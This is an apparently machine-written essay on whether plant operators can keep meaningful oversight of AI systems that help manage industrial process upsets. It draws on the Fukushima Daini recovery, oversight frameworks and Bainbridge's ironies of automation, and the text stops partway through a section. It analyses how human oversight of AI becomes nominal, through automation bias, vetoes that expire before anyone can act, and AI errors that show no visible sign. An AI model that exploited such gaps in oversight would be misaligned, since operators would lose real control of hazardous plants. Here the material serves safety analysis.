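# Can human operators remain meaningfully in the loop when AI helps keep industrial plants safe?

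## Plant safety and the operator's place in it

Refineries, chemical works and nuclear power stations run continuously, and they hold materials that can burn, poison or explode if a pressure, temperature or level leaves a fairly narrow range. Automatic equipment does nearly all the minute-to-minute work of keeping these conditions in range. Operators watch the process from a control room and handle what the equipment does not. This division of labour is decades old, but AI has begun to change it, first by advising operators and more recently by acting in their place. This raises the question of whether a person who mostly watches can still step in when it matters.

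Alhazmi (2026) reports in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* that operators still handle most abnormal situations in continuous chemical plants once a disturbance goes beyond the assumptions of the automatic control. Engineers have designed automatic recovery schemes, such as "safe parking", which moves a disturbed process to an intermediate safe operating point instead of shutting it down. But these schemes rely on fault models and switching rules written in advance, so operators still have to handle new or compound upsets.

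### A reactor whose pressure starts to rise

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulation of a hypothetical plant that makes acetone from isopropanol, a common alcohol. The reaction takes place in a heated, stirred tank and also produces hydrogen gas, which leaves through a vent valve. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, about three times atmospheric pressure. The plant's limits are specific to the simulation and are not a guide to settings on a real site, but its defences act in an order typical of industry.

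In one of the simulated faults, the vent starts to block, and the valve's maximum opening falls to 20% over ten minutes. The reaction keeps making hydrogen, but less of it escapes, so the pressure rises.

Regulatory control responds first. This is the set of automatic loops that hold flows, pressures, temperatures and levels near their set values. Once a minute the pressure loop computes a new command for the vent valve:

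valve command = b + K·e + I

Here e is the set value minus the reading, b is the valve's normal position, K is a fixed gain and I is a scaled running sum of past errors. For this loop K is negative, so a reading above the set value opens the vent. Because I keeps growing while the error lasts, the loop keeps moving the valve until the pressure returns to the set value or the valve reaches the end of its travel. This is enough for everyday disturbances but not for a blocked vent, which passes little more gas however far the loop commands it to open. The loop also cannot guard against a false reading, because it acts on the reading alone.

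The alarm comes next. It sounds when the reading crosses a threshold somewhat below the pressure at which protective equipment takes over. An alarm only provides information, and acknowledging it does not change the state of the reactor. The simulated plant has 22 alarms, and one broken component can set off several while the control loops are already working to compensate. An operator who treated each alarm as a separate problem would be responding to symptoms of the fault rather than the fault itself.

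The operator's response is the third layer. The operator has to work out from alarms and trends that the vent is the problem, choose a remedy, and apply it in time. Dividing the distance to the limit by the rate of approach gives a rough estimate of the time left. If the pressure is 3.4 bar and rising by 0.03 bar a minute, it will reach a limit of 4.0 bar in about twenty minutes. The operator can, for example, cut the feed, change a set value, or open a separate blowdown valve that gives the gas another way out. Unlike a control loop or an automatic shutdown, the operator can look for the cause. The loop compares a reading with a target and the shutdown compares it with a limit, so neither can determine why the reading changed. But people are slow and make mistakes, and they can't clear a blocked vent from a screen.

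If the operator fails or runs out of time, the safety instrumented system takes over. This separate automatic equipment brings the process to a safe state, in which the plant can stay without harm or further action. At 4.00 bar the simulated system stops the heating and commands both the vent and the blowdown valve to open fully. At 4.35 bar it also cuts the feed to 40% and trips the plant (an automatic protective shutdown). None of these actions requires a diagnosis, which makes the system dependable but also blunt. A trip stops production, and Alhazmi notes that an emergency shutdown exposes equipment to risks of its own while conditions change quickly. A correct command can also fail to have its intended effect. In this event the vent stays blocked even when the system commands it to open, so the blowdown valve has to relieve the pressure.

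The relief valve is the last safeguard. A spring holds it shut until the gas pressure lifts it, so it needs no sensor, computer or power supply. It keeps the vessel from bursting but doesn't correct whatever raised the pressure. The gas it releases has to go somewhere safe, and engineers size the valve only for the cases they foresaw.

Engineers assess such a stack of defences by multiplication. If an upset occurs f times a year and the layers that should stop it fail with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the harmful outcome occurs about f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ times a year. For example, an upset might occur once in ten years, the operator might miss one in ten, and the safety instrumented system and relief valve might each fail one time in a hundred. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently, and often they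 do not. A single faulty pressure sensor can send a wrong reading to the control loop, prevent the alarm from sounding and put a false number on the operator's screen. This is why a safety instrumented system normally has its own sensors, and the same test of independence applies to any AI added to the stack. Alhazmi acknowledges a version of this problem in his own design, where one simulation supplies both the AI's predictions and the check on its proposals.

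### What AI does in a plant

In this sequence, AI can detect an abnormality, diagnose its cause, recommend an action, or act as a supervisor, which means changing set values or running procedures above the regulatory loops.

Detection is the most established of these. Vyas and Mercangöz use a statistical method, older than today's AI, that learns how 42 signals move together in normal running and confirms a fault when three samples in a row, half a minute apart, break the pattern. The signals include valve commands as well as measurements, so the method can detect a fault when a vent has to keep opening wider to hold the same pressure, before the pressure itself moves much. Real plants already use AI for this kind of work. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), a report by Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), summarises an October 2024 roundtable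 where participants described widespread use for monitoring and early warning, and much less use with authority to act. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 uses for Britain's safety regulator, including systems that set limits on fill levels and monitor for overpressure. Many of the entries came from an anonymous survey shared on LinkedIn, so they are better evidence that such systems exist than of how common they are.

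TotalEnergies tried an AI assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on the coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that the assistant predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and that operators acted on at least two of its alerts. This shows that the tool is usable, but two alerts are far too few to show how much safer it makes the unit.

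The same pilot also covered diagnosis and recommendation. For more than 300 instrument tags on the coker, the assistant matches an alarm with past events and plant drawings and shows the response that worked best before. It was in an extended evaluation in June 2026, and the engineer in charge, Thomas Klein, thought it most valuable for newer operators. Vendors now sell more ambitious products. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* announces a set of AI agents, launched in September 2026, that detect anomalies and help staff troubleshoot them.

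When AI acts, it matters a great deal whether the plant is running normally or has been upset. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, put several AI agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with the plant's existing safety functions still in force. The company trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In an evaluation that was still under way, it reported 10 to 15% less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and far fewer manual interventions by operators. The agents had real authority, but they used it to make a process more efficient in more or less ordinary conditions.

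The use of AI to handle upsets has begun to move from simulation into practice. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-room platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the platform's agents act "on behalf of the operator" to resolve anomalies, and it was demonstrated live at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The plant's owner, Borouge, had declared that proof of concept complete in January, after trials in 2025, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). SME Channels reports that in several pilots the platform predicted alarm incidents 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average, and that Honeywell planned to put it on sale in the third quarter of 2026. These accounts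 come from the vendor and its customer. They show that AI has been allowed to act on abnormal conditions in a working plant, but not how often it acted well.

Measured results are available only from simulated plants. Alhazmi used large reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. He placed them above the control loops of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test case since 1993. Earlier AI tools for diagnosing faults on that plant only gave advice, but his models could change set values, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, run approved procedures or order a shutdown. They could not move a valve directly, and an automatic check screened each proposal. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their AI agents similar powers over the acetone plant, but the agents could not override the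 safety instrumented system.

### Novel and ambiguous events

A blocked vent is a minor problem that designers can foresee and a good procedure will cover. The dispute over the operator's role is about harder cases.

An ambiguous event is one whose readings fit several causes that call for different responses. One of the faults Vyas and Mercangöz study creates such an event on the same reactor. The pressure sensor that feeds the control loop starts to read 1.2 bar too low. The operator's screen drops from 3.0 to 1.8 bar, and the loop responds to the false reading by closing the vent to bring the pressure back up. The true pressure climbs. When it reaches 4.00 bar, the safety instrumented system, which has its own measurement, stops the heating and opens the valves. At that moment the screen shows 2.8 bar, slightly below the set value. The safety system may have reacted to a false signal,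 in which case the operator should restore normal running. Or the screen may be wrong, in which case restoring the heat would raise an already dangerous pressure. The two readings alone don't show which explanation is right, but a third gauge might.

A novel event is one that the design, the procedures, the operator's training and the AI's data did not cover. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. It disabled the backup generators and, at some of the reactors, the batteries that powered the control-room instruments. Operators were left in the dark without readings, and they used vehicle batteries to get some of the gauges working again. Their emergency procedures had depended on the instruments working.

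The usual terms for what such events demand of people come from a 1983 paper by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when an experienced operator eases the feed down while watching the trend, or a driver stays in lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a remembered rule or a written procedure, such as cutting the feed and opening the blowdown when pressure is high and the vent is fully open. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, and the person has to reason towards a goal from an understanding of how the process works.

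For the reactor, that understanding consists of a mass balance and a gas law. The amount of hydrogen in the vessel changes at the rate it is produced minus the rate it is vented, and the pressure rises with the amount of gas and its temperature. So if the pressure reading rises, the reaction is making more gas, less gas is leaving, the gas is hotter, or the reading is false. An operator who understands this can find a remedy that no procedure lists, such as removing the heat that drives the reaction when no outlet will open.

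Novel events require knowledge-based behaviour almost by definition, because rules exist only for situations that somebody foresaw. Ambiguous events often require it too, because when two rules fit, the operator needs some understanding of the process to think of an observation that would tell them apart. This reasoning is slow and laborious, and it depends on an accurate picture of the plant. Skill fade, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, can take that picture away. There is also always a risk that the operator will mistake a new situation for a familiar one and apply the wrong rule.

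Rasmussen was writing about people, but his distinction also helps in understanding the AI designs. The diagnostic stage in *OperAItor* can only choose among faults in a catalogue, so it cannot correctly diagnose a novel event. The detection stage needs no list of faults because it compares the plant with normal running. An AI of this kind could therefore raise the alarm correctly and then name the wrong cause. Alhazmi's design comes nearer to knowledge-based work because he instructs the models to produce balances of what accumulates where, but they must still pick the diagnosis from a closed list of twelve.

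### Degrees of oversight

How much say the operator keeps is a matter of degree. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the classic scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the human. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it in 2000 by pointing out that a system can stand at different levels for different functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For a control room, five degrees are enough:

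1. The human decides with advice. The AI reports that the vent looks blocked and suggests cutting the feed. Nothing happens until the operator does it.
2. The human approves each action. The AI prepares the cut in feed and the operator releases it.
3. The AI acts and the human can veto. The cut goes ahead after a minute, say, unless the operator blocks it.
4. The human can only stop the plant. The AI manages the upset, and the operator has a shutdown button and no finer control.
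5. No human. The AI and the automatic protection deal with the event alone.

The largest change comes between the second degree and the third, because it reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, the AI's proposal waits when each action needs approval but goes through when the operator only has a veto. Either default can be dangerous when pressure is rising, depending on whether the AI is right.

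The Port Arthur assistant belongs to the first degree. Some of the companies in the survey by Chambers and colleagues described the second, in which a human must approve safety-critical outputs. Experion Cognition combines recommendations with automated decisions, so it spans more than one degree. The simulated tests by Alhazmi and by Vyas and Mercangöz belong to the fifth, because software does the checking that an operator's approval would otherwise provide. These tests therefore show something about how well AI copes by itself, but little about how well a person would oversee it.

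### When oversight is meaningful

An operator's place on the ladder shows what they are allowed to do, but not whether they can do it. Oversight is meaningful when the operator can notice that something is wrong, judge it independently of the AI, and change the outcome in time. Oversight that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome is nominal.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective oversight. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. The overseer also needs self-control, the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow it through,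 and fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On their account, the first three also make a person morally responsible for the result.

Causal power, which looks like the easiest condition to meet, takes more than installing a button. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. An operator who can veto the AI's decision to reheat the reactor has no causal power if the veto expires before anyone could read the message. Nor does an operator whose only control is a command to the blocked vent. A working shutdown button is a real option, though an unattractive one because pressing it may lose a day's production.

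Epistemic access fails in the case of the false sensor, where the operator sees a normal reading of 2.8 bar. If the AI uses the same sensor, it will also classify the pressure as normal, and its agreement will look like confirmation although it only repeats the error. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse, and it is most likely with systems that are usually right. Sterz and colleagues mention a possible countermeasure in which people see the AI's output only after they have formed their own view. A control room has time for this when the limit is twenty minutes away, but probably not when it is two.

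Even a trained operator can lack self-control in the sense meant here, because the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep from drifting off, or because the operator is badly short of sleep. If the AI has held the reactor steady for eight months, the operator on the night shift may have working controls and accurate gauges and still not be looking at them when the pressure starts to change.

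Operators' intentions can go wrong even when they mean no harm. An operator who is responsible for production as well as safety has a reason to let the AI continue a little longer. Sterz and colleagues otherwise expect accountability to make operators more attentive, but they point out that having to write a report after each override may discourage people from overriding a system when they should.

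*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures oversight by its results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a more direct test than checking the four conditions, but it is hard to run in a plant where serious upsets are rare, whereas the conditions can be inspected in advance. The paper also separates three tasks of increasing difficulty. In a handover, the operator takes the reactor back when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the AI carries on without signalling a problem, and the operator has to discover that it is mistaken. In synergy, the operator must step in when the AI errs and leave it alone when it does not, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

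A control room that is well prepared for a handover could thus still be unprepared for an AI error that shows no visible sign. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The operator with the false reading and the one-minute veto is in that position, even though the log will show that a qualified person was on duty and raised no objection.

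## The case that operators are irreplaceable

The main argument for keeping operators in the control room is that sooner or later something will happen that nobody planned for. It runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot foresee every event.
2. An automatic system or an AI is dependable only within what its makers designed it for or trained it on.
3. People can reason, improvise and draw on context outside those bounds.
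4. So a person must hold authority over unfamiliar events.

Few engineers dispute that designers miss things. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, a 2026 post in a process-safety newsletter, points out that no written procedure can describe every equipment failure, weather event or loss of utilities. Operators have to follow procedures strictly, because improvising causes accidents, but they also have to depart from them when the plant behaves in ways the procedures don't cover.

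The limit on AI is more contentious. *Autonomous Operations*, a guide from the industrial analyst firm LNS Research, states that "the model cannot extrapolate". The guide would let the AI run the plant alone only in conditions that are safe and that the AI has trained on. In safe conditions outside the AI's training, fixed control logic or a person should take part. The plant should not operate at all in conditions that are both unsafe and outside the AI's training, but a tsunami or a broken valve can still push it into them.

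The newsletter post describes experienced operators who sense danger from an unusual sound or a trend that looks wrong before they can explain it. This knowledge comes from years on the unit and is rarely written down, so an AI has little chance to learn it.

The view that operators are irreplaceable is mainstream in the profession. *Five Takeaways from This Year's GCPS* (2026), a conference report from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, concludes that process safety still depends on the people who "design and operate" these systems, a larger group than the operators on shift.

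### Intelligence augmentation

In *Process safety 4.0* (2024), Arunthavanathan, Sajid and colleagues argue that taking people out of chemical plant operations raises safety concerns, and that AI should therefore work with operators instead of replacing them. They call this intelligence augmentation. AIChE's *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024) summarises their objections to using AI alone. It is opaque, adapts poorly, and can be upset by small perturbations. It also relies on historical data, so it can recognise an incident only after training on similar ones, which don't exist for a novel event.

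Augmentation covers a wide range of arrangements. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Decision-Making in Process Safety Risk Management*, Ataei Far's summary of a keynote based on the paper, distinguishes three. In "AI-in-the-loop", the AI assists and people make the final decisions. In "human-in-the-loop", people constantly monitor and influence the AI. In "human-on-the-loop", the AI runs by itself and requests human help when it is uncertain. This last arrangement is useful only if the AI can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and an AI misled by the false pressure sensor would have no sign of a problem.

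Texas A&M's *Engineers Explore Intelligence Augmentation To Improve Safety* lists the risks the group identified for both AI and augmentation. For AI, these are poor data, overreliance, a lack of contextual understanding, misinterpretation of the model, and difficulties with training and adaptation. For augmentation, they are human error in feedback, conflict between human and AI decisions, biased judgement, complexity, and unreliability. Overreliance is at least as much a risk of augmentation, though, because an operator can rely too much on an AI only if the plant still has an operator.

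Khan has since concentrated on conflict between the operator and the AI. In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) trace such conflict to differences in observation, interpretation and action. All three could occur on the acetone reactor. The operator might read 2.8 bar from the faulty sensor while the AI reads 4.0 bar from the sound one. Both might see the two readings but disagree about which is false. Or one might turn the heating back on while the other tries to keep it off. Khan (2026) argued in a September lecture, *Artificial Intelligence or Intelligence Augmentation for Safer Processes?*, that such conflicts can themselves lead to accidents and that nobody had yet properly explored their causes.

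This problem is a drawback of augmentation, because a plant with a single decision-maker can't have it. Giving the operator authority over unfamiliar events does not entirely remove it, because the operator and the AI may disagree about whether an event is unfamiliar, and then the rule does not settle who is in charge.

### The resilience-engineering view

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research, studies how people and organisations cope with surprise. Its members make a stronger claim than the chemical engineers do. They hold that people keep a system working every day through small adjustments its designers never described, and that emergencies only make this visible.

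*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two definitions of safety. Under "Safety-I", safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and people look like a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system. Under "Safety-II", it means that as many things as possible go right, and people's variability is the reason they do. The paper also distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people do it. It argues that a technical system can run by itself only while its surroundings are completely specified and nothing varies unexpectedly. Real workplaces don't meet that condition, so people adjust to what the design left out, which makes them "the adaptive solution". The paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that designers leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate.

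An operator on an old unit might know that one level gauge reads high in cold weather and that a certain valve sticks, and allow for both without telling anyone. The plant's records would show a steady process. A manager who read them, or an AI trained on them, could easily conclude that the equipment ran steadily on its own.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) offers a theory of why this happens. A system is brittle if its performance collapses suddenly when events push it past its limits. Woods calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond those limits when a surprise arrives. Every system has limits because its resources are finite and its environment keeps changing. Woods argues that most systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, and that staff in various roles hide this brittleness by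 filling the gaps. An organisation under pressure to produce more may then cut the resources that had kept it out of trouble.

Woods proposes measuring the danger by how much of its room for manoeuvre a system has used up. A pressure loop that holds 3.0 bar with its vent 95% open shows a perfect reading, but it has almost no capacity left to handle the next disturbance. He also describes three ways adaptation can fail: responses fall behind as disturbances cascade, groups work at cross-purposes, or an organisation clings to an approach that has stopped working. All three happen to groups of people, so Woods's account does not treat human adaptation as a guarantee.

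The evidence for this view comes largely from hospitals and applies imperfectly to industrial plants. Hollnagel and his co-authors concede that well-engineered industries such as aviation and manufacturing have little need for adjustment, and that their operations can often wait or stop. A refinery can usually shut down a unit when conditions are bad, while an emergency department has to stay open. A nuclear plant falls in between, because it can stop its chain reaction within seconds but has to keep cooling the fuel long afterwards.

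### Fukushima Daini, March 2011

Fukushima Daini is 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, and the same tsunami struck both nuclear stations. At Daini, the staff brought all four reactors to cold shutdown, with the reactor water below 100°C. *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* and its companion documents, from the station's owner, TEPCO, give the official account.

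The earthquake came at 14:46 on 11 March, and by 14:48 the automatic protection had shut down all four reactors. But radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a shutdown, and pumps have to carry this heat to the sea. At about 15:30 the tsunami flooded the shoreside buildings that housed those pumps and their power supplies. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost the ability to remove heat, while Unit 3 kept one of its two cooling systems. One power line from outside still worked, as did all the control-room instruments for Units 2, 3 and 4 and about half of those for Unit 1.

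The operators could not restore the cooling from the control room, but they could gain time. They kept the fuel underwater with a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam, and they released steam into the suppression chamber, where a large pool of water condenses it. As the reactor pressure fell, they switched to a substitute water supply that the company had set up for accidents. At Unit 1 the valves for this supply had lost power, so workers had to open them by hand.

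With no way to shed heat, the pools grew hotter, and early the next morning they passed 100°C in all three damaged units. The emergency centre decided to send water into them through a drain line from the cooler of a system that controls flammable gas, and operators did so. Operators had also tried switching on a containment cooler even though it had no cooling water. The temperature fell, so the supervisor for Units 1 and 2 told his colleague at Units 3 and 4, who did the same.

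Repairs could not start until someone had inspected the damage, but aftershocks and tsunami warnings continued into the night. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, a Nippon.com article based on interviews with the staff, describes how the superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, wrote the time and strength of each aftershock on a whiteboard, where everyone could see that the intervals were getting longer. At about ten o'clock he sent out four teams of ten. When they reported back, he ordered motors, cable and generator trucks from around Japan.

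The teams proposed to power the damaged units from Unit 3's surviving supply, which would have been quicker. According to the interviews, Masuda refused because overloading that supply could have knocked out the one healthy cooling system. Instead, he had cable run from a waste-processing building up to 800 metres away. TEPCO's account shows that some cable did run from Unit 3's pump building, so his refusal was probably only partial. Workers began laying cable for Unit 2, then switched to Unit 1 when the trends in its readings looked worse.

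Masuda (2014), in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima*, reports that about 200 people laid 9 kilometres of cable within a day, though according to the interviews it took 30 hours. The cable weighed more than a ton for every 200 metres, and people carried it by hand, some of them at night by the light of car headlamps. Such a job normally takes 20 people more than a month, which is at least 600 person-days. This one took 200 to 250. The crew therefore worked perhaps two or three times as fast per person as usual, and the rest of the gain came from having ten times as many people.

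A military aircraft delivered a motor for Unit 1, but TEPCO's own staff could not get it off the truck, because contractors normally did such lifting. The few contractors still on site unloaded it, and one of their engineers fitted the cable ends. TEPCO's chronology gives these times for the recovery:

| Unit | Pool passes 100°C | Heat removal restored | Cold shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 March, 05:22 | 14 March, 01:24 | 14 March, 17:00 |
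| 2 | 12 March, 05:32 | 14 March, 07:13 | 14 March, 18:00 |
| 3 | Did not happen | Never lost | 12 March, 12:15 |
| 4 | 12 March, 06:07 | 14 March, 15:42 | 15 March, 07:15 |

Unit 1 regained cooling 58 hours after the first wave. The staff estimated that another two hours without it would have forced them to vent steam from the containment into the air.

This is strong evidence that people can respond well to situations a plant wasn't designed for. The staff found uses for equipment that its designers had not intended, weighed options under uncertainty and changed their plans when the readings changed. It is weaker evidence about operators in particular, because although they did the essential work of keeping the reactors covered with water, engineers, electricians and contractors restored the cooling. About 500 people took part, and Masuda stresses that the tsunami struck on a Friday afternoon.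 Far fewer people would have been on site on a Sunday night. The staff also had more than two days, while the operator with the blocked vent has about twenty minutes.

The staff at Daini also had electricity and instruments. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) argues that people can be resilient only if the system is designed to show them that something is wrong, give them accurate information about its state in time, and provide a means of intervening. Leveson's counter-example is Fukushima Daiichi, where highly trained operators could do little without power or readings. (The operators lost the ability to cool the reactors, which had shut down automatically. Leveson writes that they could not shut down the nuclear reaction, but this error does not affect her point.) The contrast between the stations suggests that the surviving equipment mattered at least as much as the people.

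Masuda drew a similar lesson, writing that carrying a spare tyre and knowing how to fit it matters more than building a car that never has a flat. Daini now keeps spare motors and cable, and has teams that practise once or twice a month replacing motors, repairing pumps, connecting cable and clearing debris. A plant can prepare in this way for events nobody has foreseen, but it has to pay for the people and equipment beforehand.

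### Whether the limit on AI still holds

The objections in *Process safety 4.0* apply to AI that learns from one plant's past data, or that picks from a list of faults, like the diagnostic stage of *OperAItor*. The newsletter post extends them to large language models. According to the post, these models only reproduce statistical relationships, so they do well when a problem resembles earlier ones and badly when conditions are truly new.

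This is out of date as a general claim about what AI can do. The general-purpose models of 2026 solve research problems whose answers were not in their training data. An event can also be new to a plant without involving new physics. Thinking of cooling a pool through a drain line requires plant drawings and an understanding of what flows where, and a current model can work with both. Carrying the cable was physical work that neither a model nor the operators at their consoles could have done.

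A model that often reasons well about new situations may still fail in a critical one, and operators have few ways to find out beforehand. A mathematician can check a proof before relying on it, but during an upset, operators often have to apply a remedy to learn whether it works. Engineers can make an AI easier to check by restricting it, as Alhazmi did when he limited his models to twelve diagnoses, but the restriction makes the AI weak on novel events again. Some of the limits on AI in plants therefore exist because engineers chose predictability over flexibility.

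In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods recalls that he has warned about brittle automation since 1987, and that people have repeatedly replied that the next advance would cure it. Brittle collapses have kept happening. This record justifies caution about any new system, but it doesn't show that people are permanently necessary. Woods attributes brittleness to finite resources and continual change, which constrain people as much as machines. He says only that "(some) people in some roles" now supply the missing flexibility, and he thinks engineers can build more of it into autonomous systems. On his theory, then, better designs could reduce the present dependence on operators.

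### What rescues can prove

People retell the story of Daini because the danger was great and the outcome was good. Events chosen in this way can't show how often improvisation works. When an operator's intervention makes matters worse, it appears in an accident report, and when a small correction prevents trouble, it usually appears nowhere. The value of giving operators authority over unfamiliar events depends on the whole set:

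net benefit = (share of events they improve × harm avoided) − (share they worsen × harm added)

Daini shows that the first share is above zero. It does not show how large it is, and it says nothing about the second.

Leveson makes a related objection to Safety-II. She argues that past success is a poor guide to safety, because people who skip a step without harm conclude that the step was unnecessary. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. The same objection applies to an AI that has run a plant smoothly for a year. But Leveson does not want to remove the operator. She maintains that engineers have always kept people in systems for their flexibility, and that Hollnagel presents this old practice as new. Her disagreement with him is over whether anyone can judge that flexibility apart from the design of the system around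 it.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. If designers can't foresee everything and AI is unreliable outside its training, somebody has to deal with the unforeseen, but that could be an engineer on call, a repair crew or a remote team of specialists instead of the operator. When an event unfolds over days, as at Daini, a plant can assemble such people, and the operator mainly has to keep things stable until they arrive. Only the operator is available when an event unfolds over minutes. The argument therefore depends most on fast events, about which Daini provides the least evidence.

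### Ability and accountability

Defenders of the operator often combine a claim about ability with a claim about accountability. *Top 3 things you need to know about AI in Process Safety*, published by the safety software vendor Sphera, says that human judgement provides "context, accountability, and ethical oversight". Experiments can in principle test whether people grasp context better than an AI, but they cannot settle who should answer for decisions that endanger others. The people who live beside a chemical works could reasonably insist on a human decision-maker even if tests showed that an AI handled upsets better.

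The claim about accountability can therefore hold even if the claim about ability fails. But accountability alone doesn't require an operator at the console. A site manager or a company director can answer for the decision to let an AI run a plant, and at Daini the superintendent had to make the hardest choices. The claim also depends on whether the operator can fairly be held responsible. Leveson notes that operators have long been convenient scapegoats for mistakes by designers and managers, and Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only with enough knowledge and real power over the outcome. An operator might meet that standard and still handle upsets less well than the AI. Giving that operator the final say would then make the plant somewhat less safe, and the company and its regulator would have to decide whether accountability justified the added risk.

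## The case that human oversight becomes nominal

Those who favour keeping operators assume that they will be practised and well informed when something unfamiliar happens. Critics reply that automation makes this unlikely because it removes the work through which operators learn a process and keep track of it. An operator could then have a full set of controls and the authority to use them, but almost never change an outcome.

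### The ironies of automation

The classic version of this argument comes from the psychologist Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever engineers can specify and leaves the rest to the operator. These leftover tasks are often the hard ones, and nobody planned them as a job. The designer's own mistakes can also cause trouble once the plant is running.

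Much of the work left to operators is monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

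Monitoring is harder still when a computer makes the decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the human judgement that the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It is probably harder with today's AI than with the control computers of 1983. An operator can work out on paper what a pressure loop will do, but a reasoning model may propose several changes at once, for reasons that take minutes to read.

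The operator also has to take over when the automatic system fails, which requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without practice, so after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. On the acetone reactor, such an operator might open the blowdown valve too far, see the pressure plunge, close it too far and see the pressure climb again. It would then be hard to tell whether the fault or the operator's corrections caused the swings. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal running, because it usually means something has gone wrong.

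Knowledge of the process fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that this kind of knowledge develops only when people act on it and see the results. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. A plant could therefore keep a good record for twenty years after automating, and its managers could conclude that monitoring keeps operators competent, when the record depended on what the operators had learned before automation. The Port Arthur assistant seemed most valuable for newer operators, who have yet to learn the work it does for them.

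Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who control a process by hand predict what it will do next and plan how they will respond. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. The blocked vent leaves about twenty minutes before the reactor reaches its limit. An operator who starts without the picture might spend most of that time finding out what the plant is doing.

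Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. The pressure loop on the acetone reactor can hide a partly blocked vent in the same way.

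Bainbridge also finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training. A company that automated to save labour is unlikely to want to make that investment.

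### The out-of-the-loop problem

Later researchers tested these observations in experiments. They found that people who watch an automatic system notice its failures more slowly, and take over less well, than people who have been doing the task themselves. They call this the "out-of-the-loop problem". Much of this work measures situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

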